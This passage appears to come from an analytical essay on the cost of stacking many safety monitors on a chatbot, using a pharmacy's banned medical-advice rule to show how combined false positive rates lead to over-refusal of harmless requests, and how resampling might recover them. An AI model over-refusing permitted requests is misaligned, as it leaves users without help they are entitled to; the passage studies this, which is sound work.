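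A bigger doubt is whether the next rule would have a false positive rate as low as 0.05%. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about nerve agents, so a weapons classifier can let nearly all traffic through. The pharmacy's customers mostly ask about medicines, and its monitor must separate requests for medical advice, which are banned, from similar questions that are allowed. For that rule, the 26% on hard chemistry questions or Google's rates on cybersecurity may be a better guide. If 19 of the pharmacy's monitors each had a false positive rate of 0.05% and the medical-advice monitor had one of 10%, together they would refuse 10.9% of harmless requests, almost all because of the medical-advice monitor.

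Resampling could recover these requests with few extra attempts if each new draft were judged independently of earlier ones. In that case, 20 systems with a false positive rate of 0.38% each would raise the mean to only 1.08 attempts per request. It would help less when the prompt itself causes the mistake, so a company should try several new drafts for a sample of wrongly refused requests before relying on resampling.
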